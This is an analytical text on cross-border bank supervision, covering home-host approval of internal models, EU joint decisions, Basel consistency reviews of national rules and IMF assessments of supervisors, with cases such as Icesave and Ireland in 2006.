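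The 1996 market-risk rules already required some banking groups to get their internal models approved by more than one supervisor, and Basel II was going to make this far more common. The Basel Committee's *High-level principles for the cross-border implementation of the New Accord* (2003) leave the home supervisor with the final decision on the group's combined capital figure and the host with its legal authority over the subsidiary. Under the principles, the home supervisor should probably lead the approval work if the group manages its risks centrally, and the host may choose to rely entirely on that work. If a subsidiary uses its own methods or runs a worldwide line of business, the host may be better placed to lead.

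The Basel Committee expected hosts to want to accept the group's methods, because this saves work and gives banks fewer chances to exploit differences between countries. It gave the host's legal obligations and ineffective oversight of the group by the home supervisor as examples of good reasons to refuse. Neither reason applies to the group in the first table, where the home supervisor is competent and the model works for 95% of the loans. The principles have no procedure for settling that disagreement between home and host. The Committee's current Core Principles, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Home-host relationships*, likewise ask the two sides to share information and cooperate.

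### Supervisory colleges

Most of this cooperation takes place in a supervisory college, a standing group of the authorities that oversee one banking group. In the EU, the consolidating supervisor, which is responsible for the whole group, runs the college. The supervisors of the subsidiaries are members, the EBA can attend, and authorities from outside the EU may take part. Members exchange assessments of the group's risks and of its plans for surviving a crisis. They also share warning signs, such as worsening loans, and coordinate their inspections.

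Each member of a supervisory college decides under its own laws whether to approve a model or fine a bank. The college cannot make these decisions or outvote a member, and outside the EU no law requires members to reach the same decision.

The European Court of Auditors (2014), which audits EU institutions, found shortcomings in cross-border supervision and noted that the EBA had limited legal powers. More recent evidence is more favourable, but it comes from the EBA, which has a duty to promote colleges. EBA staff followed six colleges during 2025 for *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) and attended nine of their meetings. They rated cooperation as good overall and the main documents as complete and well reasoned. But the consolidating supervisor sometimes supplied most of the information and asked most of the hard questions, while hosts contributed less. Some members received papers only shortly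 before a meeting. Discussions mostly went through the group one company at a time, which makes it easier to miss a risk that several subsidiaries share.

Some colleges also settled parts of their joint capital decisions mainly in writing and discussed the proposed figures little at the meeting on the group's risks. The EBA had chosen the six colleges partly because it thought they could improve, so they may be worse than average. A separate EBA review of anti-money-laundering colleges found that most of those it monitored did too little to identify the risks their members shared.

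### The EU's joint decision on a group's model

The EU went further than the Basel Committee and wrote a procedure for disagreements into law. The Capital Requirements Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), sets the deadlines and the tie-break in Article 20. The working details are in *Joint Decision Process*, a chapter of rules that the European Commission adopted in 2015. For a group with a subsidiary in another EU country, the procedure runs as follows:

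1. The group applies only to the consolidating supervisor, which forwards the application to the other supervisors concerned within 10 days.
2. All of them check within six weeks whether the application is complete. A supervisor that does not reply counts as having found it complete. If something is missing, the group may supply it, and another six-week check follows.
3. The six-month period for a decision runs from the day the consolidating supervisor received the last missing piece. Within six weeks of that day, the supervisors set a timetable and divide the work, partly according to where the loans are. If they disagree about the timetable, the consolidating supervisor sets it.
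4. Each supervisor writes a report that recommends approval or refusal and any conditions.
5. The consolidating supervisor drafts a decision and discusses it with the others. It becomes a joint decision only when every supervisor concerned has agreed in writing.
6. If six months pass without agreement, the consolidating supervisor decides alone. It must give full reasons and take account of the others' objections.
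7. Before the six months end, any of the supervisors may refer the dispute to the EBA. The consolidating supervisor must then wait. The EBA has one month to decide, and the consolidating supervisor must follow its decision.

The result binds the supervisors in every member state concerned. The 2024 overhaul, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, did not change the deadlines, tie-break or binding effect of Article 20, but it removed operational-risk models from the article's scope. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2338* (2025) then updated the detailed rules to match. It still lets the consolidating supervisor invite supervisors outside the EU to contribute to its report if the group wants to use the model in their country, but their agreement is not required.

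This procedure favours the home supervisor. A consolidating supervisor that wants to approve a model can hear objections for six months and then approve it, unless a host takes the case to the EBA. A host that objects has to persuade either the consolidating supervisor or the EBA. In the example at the start of this section, the host would be arguing over 1.6% of the group's capital.

The host has more power over extra capital for a particular bank than over the bank's models. College members try to agree on the extra capital within four months, but if they fail, the host decides for its own subsidiary and the home supervisor decides for the group. A host that loses the argument over a model may therefore be able to recover some of the missing capital through an add-on, if it can show a risk that the model-based requirement does not cover. The home supervisor's decision on a model also does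 not affect the host's powers over liquidity.

The EBA's *Draft Implementing Technical Standards on amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/100* (2025) reports that supervisors called the procedure robust and saw no need for major changes. The consultation drew only three responses, but they included a complaint from the banking side that final approval could come several years after the first application, when the data behind the model might be out of date. The EBA acknowledged that the process was complex and replied that the six-month deadline was in a law it could not change. The procedure could be robust and approval could still take years, because the six months start only when the application is complete, and on-site inspections and repairs can take much longer.

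### Mediation between supervisors

The EBA has rarely had to settle a dispute with a binding decision, and it has published none about a model. Its *Mediation* page lists binding cases from only two years. The EBA (2018) settled a disagreement between the EU's Single Resolution Board, which plans for the failure of large euro-area banks, and the National Bank of Romania over the plans for two banking groups. The EBA (2023) ordered the Belgian deposit guarantee fund to pass on a contribution to the Spanish one after a bank moved from one fund to the other.

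Requests for mediation were also rare in earlier years. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017) reviewed the EBA's mediation powers in planning for bank failures. Its text on the EU Monitor website reports nine requests since the EBA's creation, three of them for a binding decision. The Commission noted as a weakness that the EBA could not start a binding mediation itself.

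The small number of cases could mean that colleges settle their differences, which is what the procedure is for. It could also mean that hosts give way because they expect to lose or don't want a public quarrel with an authority they must work with every year. The published record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, though the EBA's finding that hosts are sometimes the quieter members of a college gives slight support to the second.

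### One supervisor for home and host

The ECB is both home and host supervisor for the largest banks in the euro area, about 120 according to EU Reporter's *Crisis management by the European Central Bank*. A French group that wants to use its model at an Italian subsidiary now deals with one authority. The ECB also decides whether such a bank may take longer to introduce its models or go back to the standardised approach (ECB 2021). It still needs a joint decision when a group has a subsidiary in an EU country outside the ECB's remit, such as Poland or Hungary.

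National supervisors still supply much of the staff and have seats on the ECB's Supervisory Board, but the others can outvote any one of them. This ends the deadlock, but its cause remains because each country still runs its own deposit insurance. If the Italian subsidiary failed, an Italian fund would be the first to pay for its insured deposits, although the Italian supervisor had only one vote on the model. Moving the decision away from the host has another drawback, since Haselmann and colleagues found that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them.

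### Landsbanki's Icesave accounts in 2008

The Icelandic bank Landsbanki used branches to collect savings over the internet under the name Icesave, starting in Britain in October 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, which applies EU banking law, so the bank could open these branches with its Icelandic licence alone. Iceland's supervisor was responsible for the bank's solvency, and Iceland's deposit insurance scheme was responsible for the first €20,887 of each saver's money.

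In effect, the host accepted the home supervisor's judgement on everything except liquidity. The 1983 Concordat had advised hosts that doubted a home supervisor to forbid the business or attach conditions, but European law had removed most of their power to do so. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) spent part of 2008 pressing Landsbanki to move the deposits into a British subsidiary, whose capital it could have supervised. They were still negotiating when the bank collapsed on 7 October.

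About 300,000 British savers had roughly £4.5 billion in Icesave, and more than 100,000 Dutch savers had about €1.7 billion. Iceland's insurance fund could not pay. The British government froze Landsbanki's assets in the UK under an anti-terrorism law, and both governments compensated their savers and asked Iceland to repay them. Icelandic voters rejected repayment agreements in 2010 and 2011, and in 2013 the EFTA Court ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations. The sale of the bank's assets had covered the depositors' claims by 2016, but savers would have waited years for their money if the two governments had not stepped in.

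Being responsible for a branch's liquidity gave host supervisors little protection. A branch's cash belongs to the whole bank, and the Basel Committee noted in 1983 that the parent often controls a branch's liquidity directly. Recognizing home supervision also left hosts dependent on what the home country could afford. The three largest Icelandic banks had assets of about nine times Iceland's annual GDP, and the country's central bank could not lend them pounds or euros on that scale.

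A subsidiary would have given the FSA more control, but it would not have guaranteed a better outcome. Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, took British savings through a subsidiary that the FSA supervised, and the subsidiary failed the next day. The British authorities could at least transfer its online savings accounts to another bank almost immediately.

### Capital kept in the host country

Some hosts have responded by requiring foreign groups to keep more capital locally. In the United States, the Federal Reserve began in 2001 to exempt the American holding company of a well-capitalised foreign bank from its own capital minimums, reasoning that the parent could support it. Congress ended the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, with a five-year transition. In 2012 Deutsche Bank reorganised its main American holding company so that the rule would no longer apply to it.

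In February 2014 the Federal Reserve required foreign groups with at least $50 billion of American assets outside their branches to put their American subsidiaries under one holding company by July 2016, with capital to match American minimums. These companies did not have to use the internal-model calculation that applied to the largest American banks, so a credit model approved in Frankfurt or London did not lower the American requirement. Michel Barnier, then the European commissioner for financial services, had warned in 2013 that other countries might retaliate. In 2019 the EU adopted a similar rule requiring large foreign groups to put their EU banks under a European parent company, and the European Banking Authority now monitors supervisory colleges set up for such groups.

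Local requirements cost the group money by making it hold more capital. Suppose it has three subsidiaries in different countries, each with a minimum requirement of 80 million, and expects one of them to lose 50 million in a bad year but doesn't know which. If it can move capital freely, it needs 290 million to cover the three minimums and one cushion of 50 million kept at the parent. If every host supervisor insists on a separate cushion, it needs 390 million.

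| Millions | One cushion at the parent | A cushion in each subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital | 290 | 390 |
| Capital of a subsidiary that loses 50, if the parent helps | 80 | 80 |
| Capital of a subsidiary that loses 50, if the parent cannot help | 30 | 80 |
| Capital of a subsidiary that loses 100, if no capital can move | −20 | 30 |

The local cushion protects depositors when the parent cannot help, or when its home supervisor won't let money leave a weak bank. A host supervisor can require it without knowing whether the home supervisor is competent or the group's model is right. But the same rules can trap capital where it isn't needed. In the last row, the damaged subsidiary is 50 million below its minimum, while the other two have a combined surplus of 100 million that their supervisors may refuse to release.

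## Basel assessments of national rules

A host supervisor that accepts a foreign group's model also trusts that the home country has written the Basel standards into its law. The Basel Committee checks this through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which a team of officials from other members grades a country's published rules against the Basel text. Das and Byres report that several other bodies that set financial standards have copied the method.

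Reviewers follow the Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments*, last revised in November 2025. The Committee does not expect them to verify what banks do, and the programme is not meant to assess the quality of a country's supervision. A country could therefore earn the top grade even if its supervisors approved every model without reading it, as long as its rules required them to examine each one. The IMF and the World Bank assess supervision, and the Committee examines banks' results through its identical-portfolio exercises.

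### A year of review

| Months before publication | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 to 6 | The country assesses its own rules, using a form from the Committee's secretariat |
| 12 to 9 | The Committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from another member, and the secretariat then picks the team |
| 9 to 6 | The leader and the country agree on the scope, the timetable and a sample of banks |
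| 6 to 3 | The team compares the rules with the Basel text, questions the country's officials, and drafts its findings and grades |
| 3 to 2.5 | The country comments on the draft, and the deadline for changing its rules passes |
| 2.5 to 1.5 | A separate review team of three or four people checks the draft |
| 1 to 0 | The Committee approves the report and publishes it |

A team assessing the rules on risk-weighted assets typically has a leader and six assessors, with two assessors covering each part. The first goes through the Basel standard line by line and flags every national rule that does not clearly comply. The second works mainly from that list and removes differences in wording that would have no practical effect. This protects the country from trivial findings, but the second assessor normally does not reread all the rules and so is less likely to catch a gap the first missed. The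 team may also meet bankers without the country's officials present.

A national rule counts only if it is public, binds the banks and is final by the cut-off date, although banks may have up to six more months to adapt. A country that cannot finish a correction in time can ask for a delay, normally of no more than three months, but must show that the new rule would be materially better.

A country can raise its grade by correcting its rules during the review, so the grade is a poor record of how closely the country followed the standard beforehand. The arrangement still makes sense if the aim is better rules, because officials have most reason to fix a fault while doing so can still improve the grade. Each report lists the corrections in an annex, so readers can see what the review achieved.

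The Committee approves reports on its members by consensus and prints minority views as footnotes. The country under review may speak at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. The other members are also subject to these reviews, which gives them a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the Committee keeps the country's officials off the review team and removes the grades from the draft before the working group that considers questions of method sees it.

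### From a deviation to a grade

The team estimates how much each deviation from the Basel text changes the sample banks' reported ratios. The sample should cover at least 60% of the assets of the banks the standard applies to. In the next table, a bank has 100 million of capital, and its country's rules depart from Basel in three places.

| Calculation | Risk-weighted assets (millions) | Capital ratio |
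|---|---|---|
| Under the national rules | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Without a national discount on loans to small firms (+50) | 1,050 | 9.5% |
| Also without an exemption for some derivatives (+60) | 1,110 | 9.0% |
| Also without national rules on property loans that are stricter than Basel's (−150) | 960 | 10.4% |

The reviewers stop at the third row and conclude that the national rules overstate the bank's ratio by one percentage point. They are not allowed to offset the two gaps with the stricter property rules, even though the bank's ratio would be higher if the country copied Basel exactly.

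Some deviations cannot be quantified, such as a missing rule about who must oversee a model. Assessors judge these by experience. They also consider whether a gap that is harmless now could become important within about three years.

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
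| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The team grades the national rules against each part of the standard and then against the whole. Unquantified deviations can lower a grade but never raise it. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the grade of the worst part, although the Committee calls this a "soft expectation" and leaves room for judgement.

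Reviewers depend heavily on the jurisdiction under review for these estimates. In 2014 the US agencies supplied the calculations for the report on the United States, and the EBA did the same for the EU. To keep the banks anonymous, the team reviewing the EU saw only summary statistics and accepted the quality of the underlying data in good faith.

### The 2014 reports on the EU and the United States

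The Basel Committee published its assessments of the EU and the United States on 5 December 2014. A Canadian supervisor led the EU review and a Swiss supervisor led the American one. Five of the seven experts on the American review came from the European Commission or EU countries, which then included the UK.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
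| Parts graded compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Parts graded largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Parts graded materially non-compliant | Credit-risk models | Securitisation, and the standardised approach for market risk |
| Parts graded non-compliant | Counterparty credit risk | None |
| Banks in the sample | 20 | 15 |

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the EU gives the lowest grade to the rules on counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative fails to pay. Basel III required extra capital because a derivative loses value when the other party's finances weaken, but EU law exempted trades with some kinds of counterparty.

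The Basel standard lets a bank that uses credit models keep only minor portfolios on the standardised approach permanently. EU law let banks leave out much more, which was one of the two main reasons its rules on these models fell short of the standard. Banks could leave out loans to governments, many of which have a standardised risk weight of zero. Government debt that banks had left out of their models, permanently or temporarily, made up 9% of the sample banks' exposures.

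EU law also multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized firms by 0.7619, which put it about 24% below the Basel requirement. The multiplier equals 8 ÷ 10.5, so it cancels the 2.5% buffer that Basel III added to the 8% minimum. The EU told the reviewers that it introduced the discount because of local economic conditions.

The EU had been warned two years earlier. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* describes the Committee's preliminary finding that the EU's draft rules were materially non-compliant in two areas, including capital for risky assets such as low-rated government debt. The EU kept the exemption for government debt in the law it adopted in June 2013.

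On the day of the final report, the European Commission replied in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) that the EU had been unusually ambitious, applying standards designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. That does not answer the finding, because the reviewers had measured the exemptions at 20 large banks, including all 14 in the EU that the Committee considered globally important.

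The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the United States criticises the capital rules for securitisations, which are loans pooled and sold as securities. The Basel rules relied on credit ratings, but Congress had banned references to ratings in the capital rules after the financial crisis, so the American agencies used a formula instead. For some large banks, the formula gave materially lower risk-weighted assets. The agencies also made permanent a temporary Basel rule on securitisations held for trading.

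The American agencies had put many of the detailed conditions for credit models in examiners' work programmes that the public could not read, so the reviewers did not count them. On 18 November the agencies proposed adding some of the missing conditions to the published rule. The reviewers could take the proposal into account because the Committee had extended the cut-off date to the end of the month. They graded this part largely compliant and wrote that they would have been more severe without the proposal. Under the 2025 handbook a proposal would not be enough, because the rule must be final by the cut-off date.

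The programme can give important members poor ratings. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) lists six members that the Committee had found compliant in 2013 and 2014: Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada. The EU and the United States, then home to 22 of the 30 most important global banks, fell short.

The grades are a less reliable guide to whether a country's rules work. Three of the four parts with the worst grades concerned standards that the Committee was already rewriting. The EU and the United States both got the top grade for their rules on operational-risk models, and 15 months later the Committee proposed to abolish those models. The EU also got the top grade for its rules on market-risk models, but the ECB's Targeted Review later found serious faults in many of the models.

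### What the two did next

The United States amended its rules on credit models in 2015, as it had proposed. It had also agreed to consider changing the two parts with the worst grades once the Committee finished revising its own standards. The new US market-risk rules were still a proposal in 2026.

The EU changed less. During the review, it had corrected several of the problems the team first identified, as the EBA issued detailed standards. The larger gaps were in the Capital Requirements Regulation itself. Closing them would have required new legislation, as the credit-rating agency Fitch pointed out in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, suggested in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* that the ECB could improve compliance in the meantime. In 2019 the EU extended its discount for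 loans to small and medium-sized firms to cover larger loans, and its 2024 overhaul of the law kept the exemptions for derivatives.

The EU's own reasons for these exemptions therefore outweighed a low grade. The grade carries no penalty, and the Basel Committee did little to renew the pressure. Its record of assessments shows that the EU and the United States reported on their own progress each March from 2016 to 2019. It shows no second review of either one's risk-based capital rules, though Japan had one in 2016.

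### The bankers' complaint

Carney (2025), in *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP*, wrote for the American Bankers Association that the reviewers compare the texts of rules and overlook how much capital a country's rules require in total. He pointed to the American securitisation formula, which American regulators said required more capital on average than the Basel method. He also argued that American rules that went beyond Basel, such as a stricter leverage ratio and annual stress tests, should count towards compliance.

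The handbook that followed six months later addresses part of this complaint. It tells assessors to ask whether a difference in wording would substantially change the outcome, and the review team must give an opinion on whether the draft has put substance before form. The first assessor still reads line by line, but the grade depends on the effect on banks' ratios.

The Committee did not agree to give credit for stricter national rules, and it has the stronger argument. An average can hide banks that hold less capital than Basel requires. If a national formula raises the requirement by 10 million at each of four banks and lowers it by 20 million at a fifth, the average rises by 4 million, but the fifth bank falls below the Basel requirement. The reviewers found this kind of pattern in American securitisation. Stricter rules can also disappear soon after a review. Carney himself wanted regulators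 to remove many of the American ones, and in November 2025 they eased the leverage ratio he had mentioned. A grade that gave credit for that rule would already have been out of date.

His complaint is stronger when a country has a good reason to use another method. The Committee was already moving towards a formula similar to the American one when it marked the United States down. Reviewers must apply the standard in force, so they could not give the United States credit for being early.

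### The round that runs to 2030

The previous round covered two standards that do not depend on internal models. One requires banks to have stable funding, and the other limits how much they may lend to a single borrower. The round ended in December 2025 with reports on the UK, which the Committee had previously reviewed as part of the EU. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that the Committee graded the UK largely compliant on both standards.

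The new round covers the leverage ratio and the 2017–20 changes to risk-weighted assets. The second set of reviews has eight graded parts, including credit-risk models, market-risk models and the output floor. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) gives these dates:

| Due | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland, UK | Hong Kong |
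| Mid-2027 | China, EU, Indonesia, United States | |
| Late 2027 | Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa, Türkiye | Japan, Korea, Singapore |
| Mid-2028 | Hong Kong, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Saudi Arabia |
| Late 2028 | | Australia, Canada, Indonesia, UK |
| Mid-2029 | | EU, Switzerland, United States |
| Late 2029 | | Argentina, Brazil, China, India |
| Mid-2030 | | Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye |

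The EU and the United States will thus have gone more than 14 years between reviews of their risk-based capital rules. The Committee has added one measure against delay. A member that has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 will automatically be listed as non-compliant until it does.

Reviewers will also measure the effect, as of that date, of any transition longer than Basel allows. This will count against the EU and the UK, whose output floors will still be below 72.5%. The American proposal has no output floor, but this may have little effect on the US grade, since the floor would rarely have affected American banks. The proposed cap on market-risk requirements could lower the grade more if it reduces the requirements of large trading banks.

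## IMF assessments of national supervisors

Basel assessments cover only a country's published rules, so they would miss a supervisor that lacks the staff or the will to enforce those rules. The IMF looks for such weaknesses in its Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which examines how a country's financial system would cope with a severe shock, how well the authorities oversee it, and whether they could manage a crisis. If the country agrees, the assessors also grade its bank supervisor against the Basel Committee's Core Principles.

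The Committee first issued the principles in 1997 and last revised them in April 2024. The first 13 of the 29 cover the supervisor's own powers, independence, staff and methods, including whether it acts when it finds a problem. The other 16 cover what it should require of banks in areas such as capital, lending and internal audit. Assessors grade a law or procedure on how the supervisor applies it, so they need evidence from actual cases.

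### How an assessment works

Any IMF member can ask for an assessment. In 2010 the IMF made the stability part compulsory for the 25 countries and territories with the most important financial systems, and it extended the list to 29 in 2013 and 47 in 2021. The IMF counts 33 on a five-year cycle and 15 on a ten-year cycle, which adds up to 48, not 47. The FSB's *Participation in the Financial Sector Assessment Program* counts 32 on the five-year cycle, which would make the total 47. The IMF publishes a list of members whose assessments are more than 18 months late, as it did in February 2026 (IMF 2026).

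The supervisor usually grades itself first and sends the result to the IMF a month or two before the assessors arrive. The IMF sends a team of at least five or six people, with one or two for each international standard they are grading. A visit lasts about two weeks, and a country's first assessment normally takes two visits. The team is not allowed to share the confidential data it receives on individual banks, even with the IMF's Executive Board.

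Assessors give each principle one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The supervisor meets all the criteria without significant deficiencies |
| Largely compliant | There are minor shortcomings, and the authorities clearly intend to correct them within a set time |
| Materially non-compliant | There are severe shortcomings, and the evidence shows that supervision has not been effective even though formal rules exist |
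| Non-compliant | The country has not substantially adopted the principle, or supervision is plainly ineffective |

The authorities can comment on the draft and correct factual errors. They also decide whether to publish the detailed grades, so a country with poor grades can keep them private. The IMF presumes that countries will publish the main stability report, but publication is voluntary. The team leaves its full recommendations with the authorities in a confidential document.

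### The euro area in 2025

Narain, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Euro Area Financial Sector Assessment Program*, assessed the ECB between November 2024 and February 2025. At the ECB's request, they used the 2024 principles and graded it on the optional best practices as well as the essential criteria. The four assessors read laws, internal guidance and supervisory files, and met officials, auditors and bankers. They graded the ECB compliant with ten principles, largely compliant with 16 and materially non-compliant with three. The table gives some of the grades and the main reasons for them.

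| Principle | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and resources | Largely compliant | Governments and banks do not interfere in decisions, but more than half of the national authorities supplied fewer staff than they had promised |
| Supervisory techniques | Compliant | Skilled staff and excellent risk analysis, although banks leave many faults uncorrected |
| Corrective and sanctioning powers | Largely compliant | The ECB cannot directly punish some breaches and must ask a national authority to do it |
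| Major acquisitions | Materially non-compliant | Supervisors in some countries had no power to examine a bank's purchase of another company |
| Capital adequacy | Materially non-compliant | EU law departs from Basel, and the ECB has too few people to review models |
| Transactions with related parties | Materially non-compliant | EU law sets no limits on a bank's dealings with its own owners and managers |

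The assessment's text is more critical of the ECB's willingness to act than the grades are. Some of the most severe faults had gone unresolved for a long time. The ECB's scores for banks varied little from year to year or from bank to bank. The ECB had rarely used its enforcement tools, except in cases about climate risk.

The European Commission objected most to the grade for acquisitions, because the EU had already passed a directive that closed the gap. But member states had until January 2026 to put it into national law, and the assessors could count only rules that supervisors were already applying. The Commission also wanted more credit for applying Basel standards to all EU banks, much as American bankers had wanted credit for stricter national rules in the Basel reviews. The ECB welcomed most of the recommendations but regretted that the new legislation had not counted.

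### What the assessors check about internal models

The principle on capital adequacy covers internal models. It requires the supervisor to have legal powers over a model, from approving it to withdrawing permission for its use, and the capacity to judge whether the bank's estimates reasonably reflect its risks.

The ECB easily met the legal criteria, but the IMF's assessors doubted its capacity. They read samples of its model reviews and saw conditions it had imposed. They also found that in 2023 it staffed significantly fewer model investigations than it needed to, and some of those left unstaffed were required by law. Banks complained of long delays. Some had also wasted investigators' time by withdrawing applications at the last minute because they were not ready.

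Most reviews began only when a bank applied to change a model, so a bank that left a flawed model unchanged was less likely to be reviewed. Narain and colleagues recommended that the ECB choose more of the models it investigates and assign more people to investigations. Since October 2026, the ECB has let banks use some changes before an investigation, which may free staff for that work.

The IMF assessors checked the ECB's work but did not rerun any model or compare its estimates with actual defaults. They accepted the conclusion of the ECB's Targeted Review that banks could keep using their models. If the ECB's investigators had all made the same mistake, reviewing a sample of their files would probably not have revealed it.

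The grade for capital adequacy also covers decisions made by EU legislators, which the ECB does not control. The assessors objected that the EU had still not corrected several departures from Basel found in the 2014 review, and had added new ones. The EBA estimated that, because of the departures, the final Basel rules would raise banks' minimum capital requirements by 4.4 percentage points less than they otherwise would have. The ECB put the difference at more than 12 points for common equity at the largest euro-area banks. The poor grade therefore does not show how well the ECB checks models.

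### Ireland in 2006

An IMF team updated its assessment of Ireland two years before the country's banks collapsed. The IMF's *Ireland* (2006) reported that the financial sector had "continued to perform well" and that the outlook was very strong, though some economic risks could affect the quality of banks' assets. The IMF's *Public Information Notice* reported that its directors expected construction to decline smoothly but could not rule out an abrupt decline.

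The assessors had therefore noticed the building boom. They had also recommended a higher risk weight for home loans that were large compared with the value of the house, and the IMF's *Ireland*, a staff report on the economy from the same year, records that the Irish regulator raised it. The change was small. The weight rose from 50% to 100%, but only on the part of a loan above 80% of the home's value. For a loan of €300,000 on a home worth €300,000, the minimum capital changed as follows:

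Before: €300,000 × 50% × 8% = €12,000

After: (€240,000 × 50% + €60,000 × 100%) × 8% = €14,400

House prices then fell by about half. The largest losses came from loans to property developers, which this measure did not cover. From 2010 a state agency bought property loans with a face value of €74 billion from the banks for about €32 billion. The government put about €64 billion into the banks altogether, and in late 2010 it had to borrow from the EU and the IMF.

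In 2006 the Irish authorities reported that stress tests showed the main lenders could absorb a range of shocks. But a stress test covers only the shocks its designers choose, and the later fall in property prices was far outside what they considered likely. The banks also looked profitable and well capitalised, because few borrowers default while property prices are rising.

The assessors also put too much trust in the Irish supervisors. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank in 2009, investigated the failure and concluded in *The Irish Banking Crisis* (2010) that supervisors had deferred to bankers and concentrated on governance and procedures instead of checking the loans. An assessor who reads the supervisor's files can see that it examined a bank's procedures, but may not learn that the loans are bad if the supervisor never checked them.

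### The United States before 2008

The United States had never had an FSAP when the financial crisis began. Participation was voluntary, and the first American assessment ended only in 2010. The IMF did review the American economy every year. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined those reviews and found that the IMF had often endorsed American financial policy and that its views had usually resembled the Federal Reserve's.

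It is uncertain how much an assessment would have helped. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks under the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a grading of bank supervisors would not have covered them, although the wider stability assessment could have included them. Ireland's experience also suggests that high profits and capital ratios might have reassured assessors. But they would at least have had to ask who was responsible for firms that bank supervisors did not oversee, and whether anyone was watching the risk in mortgage securities.

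The IMF later acknowledged that, before it drew up the compulsory list in 2010, voluntary participation and infrequent assessments had limited the programme's usefulness. After 2010, countries could still choose whether to have their supervisors graded. The United States completed an assessment in August 2020, according to the FSB's record, but its supervisors were last graded in detail against the Core Principles in 2015, about eight years before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023.

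Switzerland volunteered to be graded by the IMF after Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) reports that significant gaps in the law hinder FINMA, the Swiss supervisor. The assessors also found that supervision relied heavily on audits by outside firms, which they considered no substitute for FINMA's own inspections. They recommended giving FINMA the power to order these audits and decide what they cover. The criticism is specific and useful, though assessors can be frank about a supervisor more easily after a large bank has failed.

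### Do better grades go with safer banks?

If the grades measure good supervision, banks in countries with high grades should be safer, other things being equal. Early studies disagreed on whether they were. Sundararajan, Marston and Basu's *Financial System Standards and Financial Stability* (2001) compared 25 countries and found no significant direct effect of compliance on bank soundness. Podpiera's *Does Compliance with Basel Core Principles Bring Any Measurable Benefits?* (2006) used grades for 65 countries from 1998 to 2002 and found that banks in countries with better grades had fewer bad loans, after allowing for differences in economic development.

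*Banking on the Principles* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008) compared the grades with ratings of banks' financial strength by the credit-rating agency Moody's. The principles on financial reporting showed the clearest link, with banks rated sounder where supervisors made them regularly report accurate financial data to the authorities and the public. The link held after the paper allowed for the quality of a country's institutions and for the possibility that sound banks lead to better grades.

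Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache then studied more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries for *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2011). They measured each bank's safety with a z-score, which adds its average return on assets to its capital as a share of assets and divides the total by the standard deviation of the return. For a bank with an average return of 1%, capital of 8% and a standard deviation of 1.5%:

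z = (1 + 8) ÷ 1.5 = 6

A bank with a z-score of six would use up its capital if its return fell six standard deviations below its average. The researchers found no robust link between z-scores and either the overall grades or the grades for any group of principles. They got the same result using a z-score for each country's whole banking system. *Does Basel Compliance Matter for Bank Performance?* (2016), by Ayadi, Ben Naceur, Casu and Quinn, tested whether banks in compliant countries run more efficiently and also found no association.

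The results for safety do not prove that supervision is useless. A country may improve its supervision because its banks have been in trouble, so good grades can coincide with weak banks. Z-scores also depend on past profits, which look high and steady during a property boom. Irish banks would have had excellent z-scores in 2006. Missing a boom in this way would usually make weakly supervised banks look too safe, but that is not evidence that the grades work. The studies give little reason to expect a higher supervisory grade to make a country's banks safer.

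### Reviews of the programme

*Evaluation of IMF finance assessments* (2006), a summary by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF and World Bank, reports that the Independent Evaluation Office called the programme a "distinct improvement" in the IMF's monitoring of financial systems.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office returned to the subject in *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019), which describes the reforms since the crisis as a "substantial upgrade" but notes that no major crisis had yet tested them. The office asked the IMF to consider spending significantly more money on financial surveillance and to recruit and keep more people with financial expertise. The IMF's directors broadly supported the recommendations in January 2019, according to the office's *2019 IEO Dialogue* (2019).

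The IMF finished its own latest five-yearly review in May 2021, when it last extended the compulsory list. The IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* gives the programme's output as 12 to 14 assessments a year, at about 3% of the IMF's direct spending. Most of that capacity now goes to the compulsory list:

32 ÷ 5 + 15 ÷ 10 = 7.9 assessments a year

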